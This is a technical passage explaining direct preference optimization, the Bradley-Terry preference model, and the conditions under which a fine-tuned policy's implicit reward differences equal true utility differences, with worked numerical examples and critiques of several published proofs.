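# When the Implicit Reward of a Fine-Tuned Policy Equals the Underlying Utility Difference

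## Preference data, utility and the implicit reward of a policy

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The method fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one response as better. Training raises the probability of some responses and lowers that of others, and the change in a response's probability determines its score, called the implicit reward. Under certain conditions, the difference between two responses' scores equals the difference in their utility, the hidden measure of quality that produced the preferences. When those conditions fail, the scores can still be computed and look just as precise, but they measure something other than utility.

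Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into instruction tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DPO belongs to preference fine-tuning, which Lambert says mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Because these qualities have no correct answers to check against, the utility people attach to them has to be inferred from their choices.

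### Prompts, responses and policies

A prompt, x, is the text a user gives the model, and a response, y, is a complete text the model could return. The model builds a response from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). The model is therefore a probability distribution over responses, called a policy and written π(y|x).

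These probabilities are tiny. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. So nearly every formula below uses logarithms, which turn the product over tokens into a sum, and compares one policy's probability with another's. The comparison is with the reference policy, π_ref, a fixed copy of the model from which training starts. That model has usually already learned to follow instructions.

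A preference record has three parts. Here is an invented one:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn? |
| Chosen response | The yellow pigment is there all summer, but green chlorophyll hides it. In autumn the tree breaks the chlorophyll down. |
| Rejected response | Because it gets cold and the leaves die. |

For its dialogue experiments, *Direct Preference Optimization* used an Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Each conversation ends with two candidate replies and a label for the one that a human preferred. The records don't include how much better the preferred reply was, who chose it, or whether another person would have made the same choice.

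### What choices can reveal

We assume that every response y to a prompt x has a utility U(x,y), a score that nobody observes directly. We also assume that people's choices between two responses depend on the difference between their utilities.

Suppose that Ana's utility is 3 for the answer about pigment and 1 for the answer about cold weather, while Ben's utilities are 103 and 101. The gap is 2 for both of them, so they choose with the same probabilities, and no amount of preference data can distinguish their utilities. If Ana also got 100 extra units of utility for every answer about leaves but not for answers about tax returns, her labels would stay the same, because no record compares an answer about leaves with an answer about tax returns. In general, adding any number c(x), called a prompt constant, to the utilities of all responses to a prompt x changes no choice probability. *Direct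 Preference Optimization* states this as a lemma about reward functions and notes that the problem was already known from older models of choice.

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt do not determine the absolute level of utility. If a method scores an answer about leaves 4 and an answer about tax 2, the first is not necessarily the better answer to its question.

The size of a utility gap is harder to recover. If Ana always picks the response with higher utility, a gap of 2 and a gap of 0.001 produce the same records. We can recover sizes only if people sometimes pick the response with lower utility, and do so more often when the two utilities are close. We also need a rule that converts the size of a gap into how often this happens.

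### The Bradley-Terry model

The rule that DPO uses is the Bradley-Terry model. Under it, a labeller prefers response y₁ to response y₂ with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( U(x,y₁) − U(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the logistic function, takes any number and returns one between 0 and 1. A function in this role, turning a utility difference into a probability of preference, goes by the name of link function. Some values:

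| Utility gap | Probability of preferring the first response | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 55 to 1 |

Reading the table backwards gives the utility gap from the preference rate. If 73 of every 100 labellers prefer the first response, the gap is the log-odds, log[p/(1−p)] = log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The model therefore fixes the unit of utility as well as the meaning of a difference. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe the reward in this model as "scale-free", which is imprecise. Adding 10 to both utilities leaves the probability unchanged, but doubling both turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88.

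The model also makes a testable prediction. If people prefer A to B and B to C, each with probability 0.73, then under the model each gap is about 1, the gaps add up to about 2, and people must prefer A to C with probability 0.88. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces a 1955 argument for the converse, that the Bradley-Terry formula follows from requiring odds to multiply along such a chain.

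The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry model in 1928 as a way to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. By then the psychologist Louis Thurstone had described a choice as a comparison of two noisy impressions, in which the person picks whichever is stronger at that moment. The distribution of the noise determines the formula. Normally distributed noise gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model, and noise from an extreme-value distribution (the kind that describes the largest of many random draws) gives Bradley-Terry. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data almost equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence about which kind of noise people have.

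Economists adopted the same idea under the name random utility. In an essay for Access Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden recalled drawing on Thurstone and other psychologists to model how individual travellers choose between car, bus and train. Before San Francisco's new rail system opened, McFadden's team forecast that it would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden adds that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, since it had overestimated how willing people were to walk to a station. A model can therefore closely predict the total of people's choices even when some of its utilities are wrong.

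### The two-stage method

Before DPO, the usual way to train on comparisons was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a model that can already follow instructions and proceeds in two stages.

In the first stage, developers fit a reward model. This is a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, r(x,y), as an estimate of utility. Fitting means adjusting the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. Write y_w for the chosen response (the winner) and y_l for the rejected one (the loser). The loss for one record is then

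−log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ),

which is small when the chosen response has a much higher reward than the rejected one.

The second stage leaves the reward model fixed and changes the policy. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the responses that the policy generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here, the divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows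 when the new policy often produces responses that were rare under the reference.

For a prompt with only two possible responses, the reference policy might give each a probability of 0.5, and the new policy might give them 0.9 and 0.1. The logarithms of the ratios of new to reference probability are then 0.59 and −1.61, and their average under the new policy is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or 0.37. The penalty for this shift is the average multiplied by a positive number β. At β = 1 the penalty is 0.37 units of reward, so the shift is worthwhile only if it raises the expected reward by more than that. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.037.

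Without the penalty, the best policy under this objective would put all its probability on whichever response has the highest reward. Raheja and Pochhi give this loss of variety as one reason for the penalty. Another reason is that the reward model is only an estimate, fitted on a limited set of responses, and it may assign a high reward to low-utility responses far from the reference policy. The penalty discourages the policy from moving toward such responses.

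The method works but is cumbersome. Liu and colleagues note that it requires a separate reward model, that its reinforcement learning stage is unstable, and that the most common algorithm for that stage, proximal policy optimization, needs an additional network to estimate future reward.

### The DPO loss and the implicit reward

DPO replaces both stages with a single loss, which it applies directly to the policy:

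L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ) ].

Here E is an average over preference records. The first ratio is above 1 if training has made the chosen response more probable than it was under the reference policy, and the second ratio makes the same comparison for the rejected response. Taking logarithms places a doubling and a halving at equal distances from zero. β is the same number as in the two-stage method, and σ converts its argument into the Bradley-Terry probability that a labeller would make the recorded choice. Training adjusts π to minimize the loss and keeps π_ref fixed.

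This is the reward model's loss with one substitution. Where r(x,y) stood, there is now

r̂(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

the implicit reward. The reason why this particular expression can take the place of a reward lies in the solution of the penalised objective above.

A calculation shows how the implicit reward differs from plain probability. The numbers are invented:

| | Reference probability | Probability after training | Ratio | Implicit reward at β = 0.1 |
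|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4 | 0.139 |
| Rejected response | 10 × 10⁻²⁰ | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.5 | −0.069 |

After training, the policy is still more likely to produce the rejected response than the chosen one, but the implicit reward is higher for the chosen response by 0.208 because it depends only on how much training changed each response's probability. The corresponding Bradley-Terry probability is σ(0.208), or 0.55, and the loss on this record is 0.59. At the start of training, when the trained and reference policies are identical, every implicit reward is zero and the loss on every record is log 2, or 0.69.

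The size of these numbers depends heavily on β. For an implicit reward difference of 1 at β = 0.1, training has to change the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. At β = 0.5, a factor of 7.4 is enough. Because responses are long, even the larger factor can come from small changes to each token. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, write the implicit reward as a sum over tokens, which shows that a 200-token response reaches the factor of 22,000 if the probability of each token rises by about 5%.

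Anyone with two policies can compute r̂ for any response to which both give a probability above zero, regardless of the training between them. Its definition doesn't mention utility or DPO, so we need an argument to show that it is a reward in any useful sense.

### When do the two differences agree?

The question for everything that follows is when, for two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt,

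β log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] = U(x,y₁) − U(x,y₂).

The left side is the implicit reward difference, which one can compute from the two policies, and the right side is the utility difference, which nobody can observe. Both sides compare responses to the same prompt, so any term that depends only on the prompt cancels. If the equation holds for every pair of responses, the policy has reward-utility equivalence. This is a much stronger property than ranking responses correctly, because a policy could rank every pair correctly and still have implicit reward differences ten times larger than the utility differences.

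People already use implicit rewards in ways that depend on the equation to different degrees. The benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) includes them among the reward models whose rankings it tests. It leaves β out of the formula, and this omission changes the size of every gap between rewards but not their ranking.

Data selection can depend on the size of the implicit reward gap between two responses, as well as on which response has the higher reward. Qi and colleagues used a DPO-trained model to compute the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one for each record in a dataset, and kept the tenth of the records with the lowest values. Models trained on this tenth did better than models trained on the full data in over 67.5% of their comparisons. Qi and colleagues interpret a small gap as a hard and therefore informative case. If the implicit reward gap equals the utility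 difference, a gap near zero means a near tie in utility. But they rank by the signed value, so the records selected first can have negative gaps, and under this equation those "hard" cases would be labelling errors, in which the labeller chose the response with the lower utility. If the equation fails, a small gap may mean only that DPO training hardly affected the first model's treatment of either response. The improvement in training is real either way, but it is not evidence for one of these interpretations over the others.

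Whether the equation holds matters most when someone uses the implicit reward to judge what a model was trained to value. Suppose an auditor finds that a frank answer has an implicit reward 1 unit above that of a flattering answer to the same question. If the equation holds and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the people behind the data would prefer the frank answer about 73% of the time. If it doesn't hold, the same 1-unit difference could come from the setting of β, a quirk in the labels, or comparisons that never included a flattering answer.

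## The proof of equivalence and the conditions it needs

Two proofs show that implicit reward differences can equal utility differences. The first solves the two-stage method's penalised objective exactly and derives the utility from the solution. It involves no preference data, so it can't show on its own what DPO training does. The second finds the minimum of the DPO loss and needs more conditions.

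We can check each step on a prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C, whose utilities are 1, 0.4 and 0. The reference policy assigns them probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the reverse order of their utilities, and β is 0.5.

### Solving the penalised objective

*Direct Preference Optimization* starts from the objective that the second stage of RLHF maximises. With the true utility in place of the reward model, the objective for one prompt is

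J(π) = Σ π(y|x) U(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

where both sums run over all responses y. Both are averages under π, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log[ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(U(x,y)/β) ) ].

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator doesn't sum to 1 over responses. Dividing it by its own sum makes it a probability distribution:

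Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(U(x,y)/β),

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(U(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The sum Z(x) is called the partition function. In terms of π\*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π\* are identical, so π\* alone maximises the objective.

In the example, the factors exp(U/β) are e² = 7.39 for A, e^0.8 = 2.23 for B, and 1 for C. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 1.478, 0.668 and 0.500, which add up to Z = 2.645. Dividing by Z gives the optimal policy, which is 0.559, 0.252 and 0.189. Its objective value is β log Z, or 0.486. The reference policy scores 0.32, and always answering A scores 0.195, because the penalty of 0.805 is subtracted from A's utility of 1.

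The next step is to turn the formula for π\* around. Taking logarithms and solving for U gives

U(x,y) = β log[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt. When we subtract the equation for one response from the equation for another, it cancels:

β log[π\*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π\*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] = U(x,y₁) − U(x,y₂).

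This is reward-utility equivalence, and the example confirms it:

| Response | Utility | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.559 | 0.514 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.252 | −0.086 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.189 | −0.486 |

The implicit reward of A exceeds that of B by 0.6 and that of C by 1.0, exactly as the utilities do.

The argument works for any function U, even one unrelated to human choices. DPO connects U to human choices by substituting the expression for U into the Bradley-Terry formula. Z(x) cancels there too, leaving a preference probability written entirely in terms of a policy. The DPO loss uses this probability.

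### Reward classes and the prompt constant

Theorem 1 of *Direct Preference Optimization* shows that replacing a separate reward network with a log-ratio of two policies does not restrict which preferences the method can fit. Two reward functions are in the same class if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone. The theorem states that, if β is positive and π_ref gives every response a probability above zero, every class contains a reward of the form β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] for some policy π.

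The proof constructs a reward r̂ by taking any reward r in the class and subtracting β log Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so r̂ is in the same class. Subtracting it also makes π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β) sum to 1 over all responses, so this product is a policy, and r̂ is its implicit reward.

An accompanying proposition establishes that each class contains only one such reward. If r̂ and r̂ + c(x) were both implicit rewards, both corresponding sums would have to equal 1. That would require exp(c(x)/β) = 1, so c(x) must be zero. Preference data do not determine the constant for each prompt, but the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 does. The implicit reward equals the true utility plus this constant, which is −β log Z(x), or −0.486 in the example.

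This constant doesn't measure quality. B has a positive utility but a negative implicit reward. If every utility rose by 10, Z(x) would grow to offset the increase, and the implicit rewards would stay the same. Changing the reference policy does change them. If the reference probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the constant would be −0.759 and the implicit rewards would be 0.241, −0.359 and −0.759, with the same differences as before. So the sign of an implicit reward doesn't show whether a response is good, and comparing implicit rewards across prompts mixes utility with two unrelated constants.

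Theorem 1 concerns only what a policy can represent. Whether training finds the right policy depends on the loss.

### Minimising the loss on a pair

Suppose labellers prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p. With unlimited data, y₁ is the chosen response in a share p of the records for this pair, and y₂ is the chosen response in the rest. Write d for the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. The population loss for the pair is

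ℓ(d) = −p log σ(d) − (1−p) log σ(−d).

The derivative of σ(d) is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), and with this the derivative of the loss simplifies to

ℓ′(d) = σ(d) − p.

The second derivative, σ(d)σ(−d), is always positive, so the loss has a single minimum, where σ(d) = p. Solving for d gives d = log[p/(1−p)], the log-odds of the preference. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, then p = σ(U₁ − U₂), so the minimum is at d = U₁ − U₂.

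This proof makes no use of the penalised objective or the partition function. In the example, A beats C with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and the loss on that pair behaves as follows:

| Implicit reward difference d | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population loss | 0.693 | 0.609 | 0.582 | 0.665 | 0.855 |

The loss rises again beyond d = 1 because labellers chose C in 27% of the records. The loss on each of those records grows as the policy favours A more strongly over C. Without them, a larger d would always give a lower loss.

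A single policy has to fit every pair in the dataset. For responses A, B and C, d for A over C must equal d for A over B plus d for B over C, because all three values come from the same implicit rewards. Minimizing the loss for each pair separately gives d = 0.6 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 1.0 for A over C. These values satisfy the constraint because utility differences add in the same way. One policy can therefore reach all three minima at once, and no policy can do better. The result is the same even if the dataset compares A with C a thousand times as often as A with B, provided that it compares both.

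The result would be different if labellers preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of implicit rewards can reproduce such a cycle. DPO would produce a compromise that depends on how often each pair appeared.

The data need not include every pair. If the dataset compares A with B and B with C, the difference between A and C follows by addition. In general, if a chain of comparisons links every response to every other, then at the minimum of the loss every implicit reward must equal the utility plus one shared constant. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, that constant is −β log Z(x), and the policy is π\*. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then the same one that maximises the penalised objective.

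The constant is determined only if the comparisons cover every possible response. Otherwise, probability can move between compared and uncompared responses without changing the implicit reward differences among the compared ones.

The value of β doesn't affect the minimum in d either. At β = 0.1, the example's optimal policy has probabilities of about 0.996, 0.004 and 0.0001. This is far more concentrated than at β = 0.5, but the implicit reward differences are still 0.6 and 1.0.

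*PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) uses the log-odds identity outside DPO, to steer a language model while it generates text, without changing the model. For each context, it fixes the completion that the reference policy generates by always taking the most probable next token. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward of any other completion minus the reward of the fixed one equals the log-odds that people prefer the other completion to the fixed one.

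We can check this with C as the fixed response. A beats C at odds of 2.72 to 1, and B beats C at 1.49 to 1. Raising these odds to the power 1/β, which is 2, gives 7.39 and 2.23, the same factors as in the calculation of π\*. Someone who knew the preference rates and the reference probabilities exactly could therefore calculate the optimal policy without any training.

### The conditions, step by step

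The proof from the loss uses six conditions, each at an identifiable point:

| Condition | Step that uses it |
|---|---|
| Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, with utility measured in log-odds | Replacing log[p/(1−p)] with the utility difference, and reaching the minima for all pairs at once |
| Unlimited data | Putting the true probability p into the loss, where a real dataset has only an observed share |
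| Connected comparisons | Adding up differences to reach pairs that nobody compared |
| A reference policy with full support, meaning a probability above zero for every response | Dividing by π_ref, and representing every reward class |
| Realizability | Assuming that a single policy in the trainable class has all the required differences |
| A global minimum | Setting the derivative to zero for every pair |

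The proof from the penalised objective needs only full support, realizability and an exact optimum, because it takes the utility as given.

Full support is the easiest condition to satisfy, because a standard language model gives every next token, and therefore every response, a positive probability. The condition that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model covers the scale of the utilities as well as the logistic form, which is easy to overlook. If people chose with probability σ(2ΔU), training would recover 2ΔU rather than ΔU. The loss is convex in d but not in the weights of a neural network, so a training run can stop before reaching the global minimum, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

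Real training satisfies none of the six conditions perfectly, so it helps to know how errors build up. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar list to analyse its own training method, with explicit allowances for error. The analysis allows the best available policy to miss its target by a small amount, the observed preference rates to differ from the true ones by an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, and the optimiser to stop slightly short of the minimum.

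They also require a connected comparison graph of limited diameter. The diameter is the largest number of comparisons needed to link any two responses, and it is limited because errors can add up along a chain. If each compared difference is off by 0.1, the difference between two responses four comparisons apart can be off by 0.4.

### Is the log-ratio the only reward that works?

Theorem 1 shows that the log-ratio can represent any class of rewards, but it does not rule out other expressions that could do the same. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a uniqueness result under an assumption about what the preferences contain.

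The proof starts with a reference policy, π_ref, and a target policy, π\*, that training should reach. The differential information distribution, q, is each response's target probability divided by its reference probability, rescaled so that the results sum to 1. The name comes from Bayes' rule, since q describes the evidence that would update someone's beliefs from π_ref to π\*. For the three responses, the ratios are 2.79, 0.84 and 0.38, and q is 0.696, 0.210 and 0.094.

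The theorem assumes that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is σ(β log q(y₁) − β log q(y₂)). It concludes that fitting preferences recovers the target policy π\* if and only if the reward has the form β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + C, where C is a constant. A perfect fit makes differences in reward equal differences in β log[π\*(y)/π_ref(y)]. For the fitted policy π to be π\*, the reward must be the same expression with π in place of π\*, up to the constant C.

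If we drop the reference policy and use β log π(y) as the reward, we also get the wrong policy. Fitting the example's preferences exactly then gives a policy proportional to exp(U/β), which is q itself. Its probabilities are 0.696, 0.210 and 0.094, while the target's are 0.559, 0.252 and 0.189.

The uniqueness depends heavily on the assumption about preferences, which in effect requires the target policy to be the optimum of the penalised objective for the utility behind the labels. Won and colleagues note that if preferences reflected the target policy directly, with π\* in place of q in the formula, then β log π(y) would be the right reward. The theorem therefore identifies the correct reward for a particular relation between preferences and target, but it doesn't establish that human preferences have that relation to any policy we would want. The proof also assumes full support and data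 that cover all possible responses.

Won and colleagues give a method for constructing data that satisfy the assumption. The chosen response comes from π_ref, and the rejected response comes from a worse policy whose probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y)[π_ref(y)/π\*(y)]^β. In the example, the worse policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.095, 0.260 and 0.645. A record with A chosen and C rejected then has probability 0.2 × 0.645 = 0.129, and the reverse has probability 0.5 × 0.095 = 0.048. The odds are 2.7 to 1, as the Bradley-Terry model requires for a utility gap of 1. Data can therefore fit the model exactly even when, as here, no person judged the responses and the "utility" is only a contrast between two sources of text.

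### The lemma for graded utilities

In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) start from observed utilities, whereas most work on DPO treats the utility underlying the labels as unobserved. They generate eight solutions to each of 450 mathematics problems, using eight different strategies, and a language model scores every solution between 0 and 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. A solution with sound reasoning and one arithmetic slip might score about 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one about 0.2.

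Their Lemma 3.3 states that, at the global minimum of the DPO loss, any two solutions to the same problem differ in implicit reward by exactly as much as they differ in score. Each solution's implicit reward is therefore its score plus a constant c(x) that depends only on the problem. A corollary is that the trained policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(U(x,y)/β), the same optimum as before. The mathematics is the same for graded scores because U was already a real number, but anyone can compare graded scores with the implicit rewards to test the equality.

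The lemma is correct under the six conditions, but its published proof omits the decisive step. The proof starts with a pair in which the first solution has the higher utility and uses the loss −log σ(Δr), where Δr is the implicit reward difference. This loss has no minimum, because its derivative, σ(Δr) − 1, is negative for every finite Δr. Yet the next step assumes a global minimum at which the predicted preference probabilities match the true ones. That holds for the two-sided loss, whose derivative is σ(Δr) − p, where p is the true probability that the first solution is preferred. Adding the missing second term, which covers the opposite preference, fixes the proof in one line.

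A harder problem is that the training data don't fit the lemma. Mohsin and colleagues build their pairs so that the solution with the higher score always wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with scores between 0 and 1, even the largest possible gap would give the better solution only a 73% chance of winning. The average gap in their first stage of training is 0.35, which corresponds to 59%, so the worse solution should win about 41% of pairs with that gap. In their data it never wins, so the lemma describes what DPO would learn from a different dataset built on the same scores.

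The first stage compares the best of the eight solutions with each of the others, so all eight are connected through the best one. The proof calls the constant c(x) arbitrary, which is right when the comparisons cover only eight of all possible texts. If they covered every possible text, c(x) would be −β log Z(x).

### Implicit reward and probability can rank responses differently

Mohsin and colleagues add a remark that the trained policy ranks solutions correctly by their utility differences. This doesn't follow from the lemma. Dividing the formula for π\* at one response by the same formula at another, and taking logarithms, gives

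log[π\*(y₁|x)/π\*(y₂|x)] = log[π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] + (U(x,y₁) − U(x,y₂))/β.

The utility difference is only one of the two terms on the right, so if the reference policy favours the worse response strongly enough, the optimal policy favours it too.

This problem does not show in the example at β = 0.5, because the optimal policy reverses the reference policy's ranking of C above B above A. At β = 2, the penalty for moving is four times as large, and the optimal probabilities of A, B and C are 0.276, 0.306 and 0.418. The policy still produces C, the worst response, most often. The implicit rewards are 0.642, 0.042 and −0.358, so A's exceeds B's by 0.6 and C's by 1.0, and reward-utility equivalence holds exactly.

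### The dispute over conditional equivalence

Yang and colleagues build a criticism of DPO on cases in which the optimal policy favours the worse response. They argue that its derivation hides an assumption, namely that the policy optimal for RLHF gives each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. By the formula above, this means that

log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] > −(U(x,y_w) − U(x,y_l))/β

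for every pair in the data. Their Theorem 3.5 states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this condition holds. When it fails, they say, RLHF still makes its intended trade-off between reward and the KL penalty, while DPO only improves the preferred response relative to the reference policy.

We can test the theorem on a pair that violates the condition. Suppose the reference policy favours the worse response by 10 to 1, the utility difference is 1, and β is 1. Under the reference policy, the log-ratio of the better response to the worse one is log(1/10) = −2.30, but it must be above −1 to meet the condition.

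For RLHF, the optimal log-ratio is −2.30 + 1 = −1.30, so the policy still favours the worse response by about 3.7 to 1. For DPO, Bradley-Terry labellers prefer the better response with probability 0.731, and the loss is lowest when the implicit reward difference is 1. The policy's log-ratio must then be 1 higher than the reference policy's, which again gives −1.30. Both methods therefore give the same policy, and its implicit reward difference equals the utility difference even though the condition fails.

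The proof of the theorem fails at the step meant to show that the condition is necessary. That step shifts a little probability from the RLHF optimum towards the preferred response and concludes that the DPO loss falls, but the loss falls only on records in which the better response won. In the test case, raising the implicit reward difference d from 1 to 1.2 lowers the loss on those records, −log σ(d), from 0.313 to 0.263. On the other 27% of records, the loss rises from 1.313 to 1.463. The average over all records rises from 0.582 to 0.586, so the RLHF optimum is also the DPO optimum.

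The same step is also weak because it never uses the assumption that the proposed condition fails. Shifting probability towards the preferred response lowers −log σ(d) for any reference policy, including one that already ranks the pair correctly. If the better response won every comparison, DPO would have no finite optimum and would differ from RLHF for any reference policy. With Bradley-Terry labels, the remaining conditions make the two methods agree for any reference policy, so the proposed condition does not determine whether they agree in either case.

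Parts of the paper's appendix support this reading. Yang and colleagues write that the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever response the optimal policy favours. They say the two objectives are equivalent only under the assumption because DPO pushes the log-ratio towards infinity, which is true only of one-sided labels. In a later proof, they give the same formula for the optimal log-ratio under DPO as under RLHF. They acknowledge that when their condition fails, RLHF too produces a policy that favours the worse response.

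The condition does correctly predict whether the optimal policy is more likely to generate the preferred response than the rejected one, which matters to anyone who will use the model. In the test case, lowering β below 0.43 would reverse the order, since the utility term would then exceed log 10. A better reference policy could also reverse it. The implicit reward difference would stay at 1 in either case.

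Yang and colleagues estimate that 45.5% of the pairs in a standard preference dataset violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The figure provides little information about utility, because the log-ratio under the reference policy has a standard deviation of about 47 across pairs, while the average utility term is 0.20. For nearly all pairs, the condition therefore depends on whether the reference policy already favoured the chosen response. Length alone could often determine which response it favours, because every extra token lowers a response's probability. For example, fifty extra tokens with probability one half each lower the log-probability by 35.

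The size of the utility term is also suspicious. A value of 0.20 at β = 0.1 means an average reward difference of 0.02. If that were in log-odds, labellers would pick the better response only 50.5% of the time. The reward scores were probably on some other scale, in which case the estimate doesn't measure the intended condition.

Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimization (CPO), which subtracts a margin from the implicit reward difference inside the DPO loss to enforce the ranking they want. In one experiment, they deliberately degraded the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% of the data, then trained on the rest. A language model judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of conversational requests. The length-corrected win rate was 27.6% for CPO and 17.2% for DPO. With the ordinary reference policy and an older judge, the rates were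 26.6% for CPO and 25.1% for DPO.

These results are a reason to add a margin when the reference policy is poor. But by the formula Yang and colleagues derive, the implicit reward difference at CPO's optimum is the utility difference plus the margin, which varies from pair to pair. CPO may well produce better answers than DPO, but it gives up reward-utility equivalence to do so.

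## Counterexamples from limited policies and missing comparisons

Implicit reward differences can differ from utility differences even if every label follows the Bradley-Terry model and the supply of labels is unlimited. The network may have no parameter setting that matches the utility, in which case the realizability condition fails. The data may also lack the comparisons needed to determine the utility, in which case the connected comparisons condition fails.

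### The surface of possible implicit rewards

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different responses of 200 tokens. Each has its own implicit reward, but a model with 8 billion parameters uses the same parameters to determine all of them. The implicit rewards of all responses form one point in a space with one dimension per response. Changing the parameters moves this point only along a surface of at most 8 billion dimensions. Almost every utility function is a point off this surface.

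Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does with such a utility. The population loss on a pair has two parts. One is the entropy of the labels, which no policy can change. The other is the KL divergence between the true preference probability and the one that the policy implies. Minimising the DPO loss therefore means minimising

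Σ n(y,y′) KL( σ(U(y) − U(y′)) ‖ σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) ),

where n(y,y′) is the number of times that the data compare y with y′. In other words, DPO finds the point on the surface nearest to the true utility, with this sum as the measure of distance. If the utility lies on the surface, the distance is zero and the frequencies n don't matter. If it lies off the surface, a mismatch on a common pair costs more than the same mismatch on a rare pair, so the frequencies help to decide which point is nearest.

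We can't tell from counting dimensions how far real utilities lie from the surface. People's preferences may be simple enough for a large network to match them closely. The count shows only that error is possible, and we need an example to see how bad it can be.

### A best response that training makes less likely

The example from Gopalan and colleagues has three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with utilities 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it gives each response probability one third.

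With α = βθ, the implicit rewards are α, −α and 0, minus a shared constant, so apart from that constant the reward vector is a multiple of [1, −1, 0]. Gopalan and colleagues derive this form with a large-β approximation, but for implicit reward differences it is exact at any β.

No value of α fits all three pairs. Matching the gap between y₁ and y₂ requires α = −0.5, matching the gap between y₁ and y₃ requires α = 1, and matching the gap between y₂ and y₃ requires α = −2. DPO has to compromise. With n₁₂, n₁₃ and n₂₃ for the numbers of comparisons, the derivative of the loss is zero when

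2n₁₂[σ(2α) − σ(−1)] + n₁₃[σ(α) − σ(1)] − n₂₃[σ(−α) − σ(2)] = 0.

The left side rises with α, and at α = 0 it equals 0.462n₁₂ − 0.231n₁₃ + 0.381n₂₃. The solution is therefore positive, with y₁ above y₂, exactly when

n₁₃ > 2n₁₂ + 1.65n₂₃.

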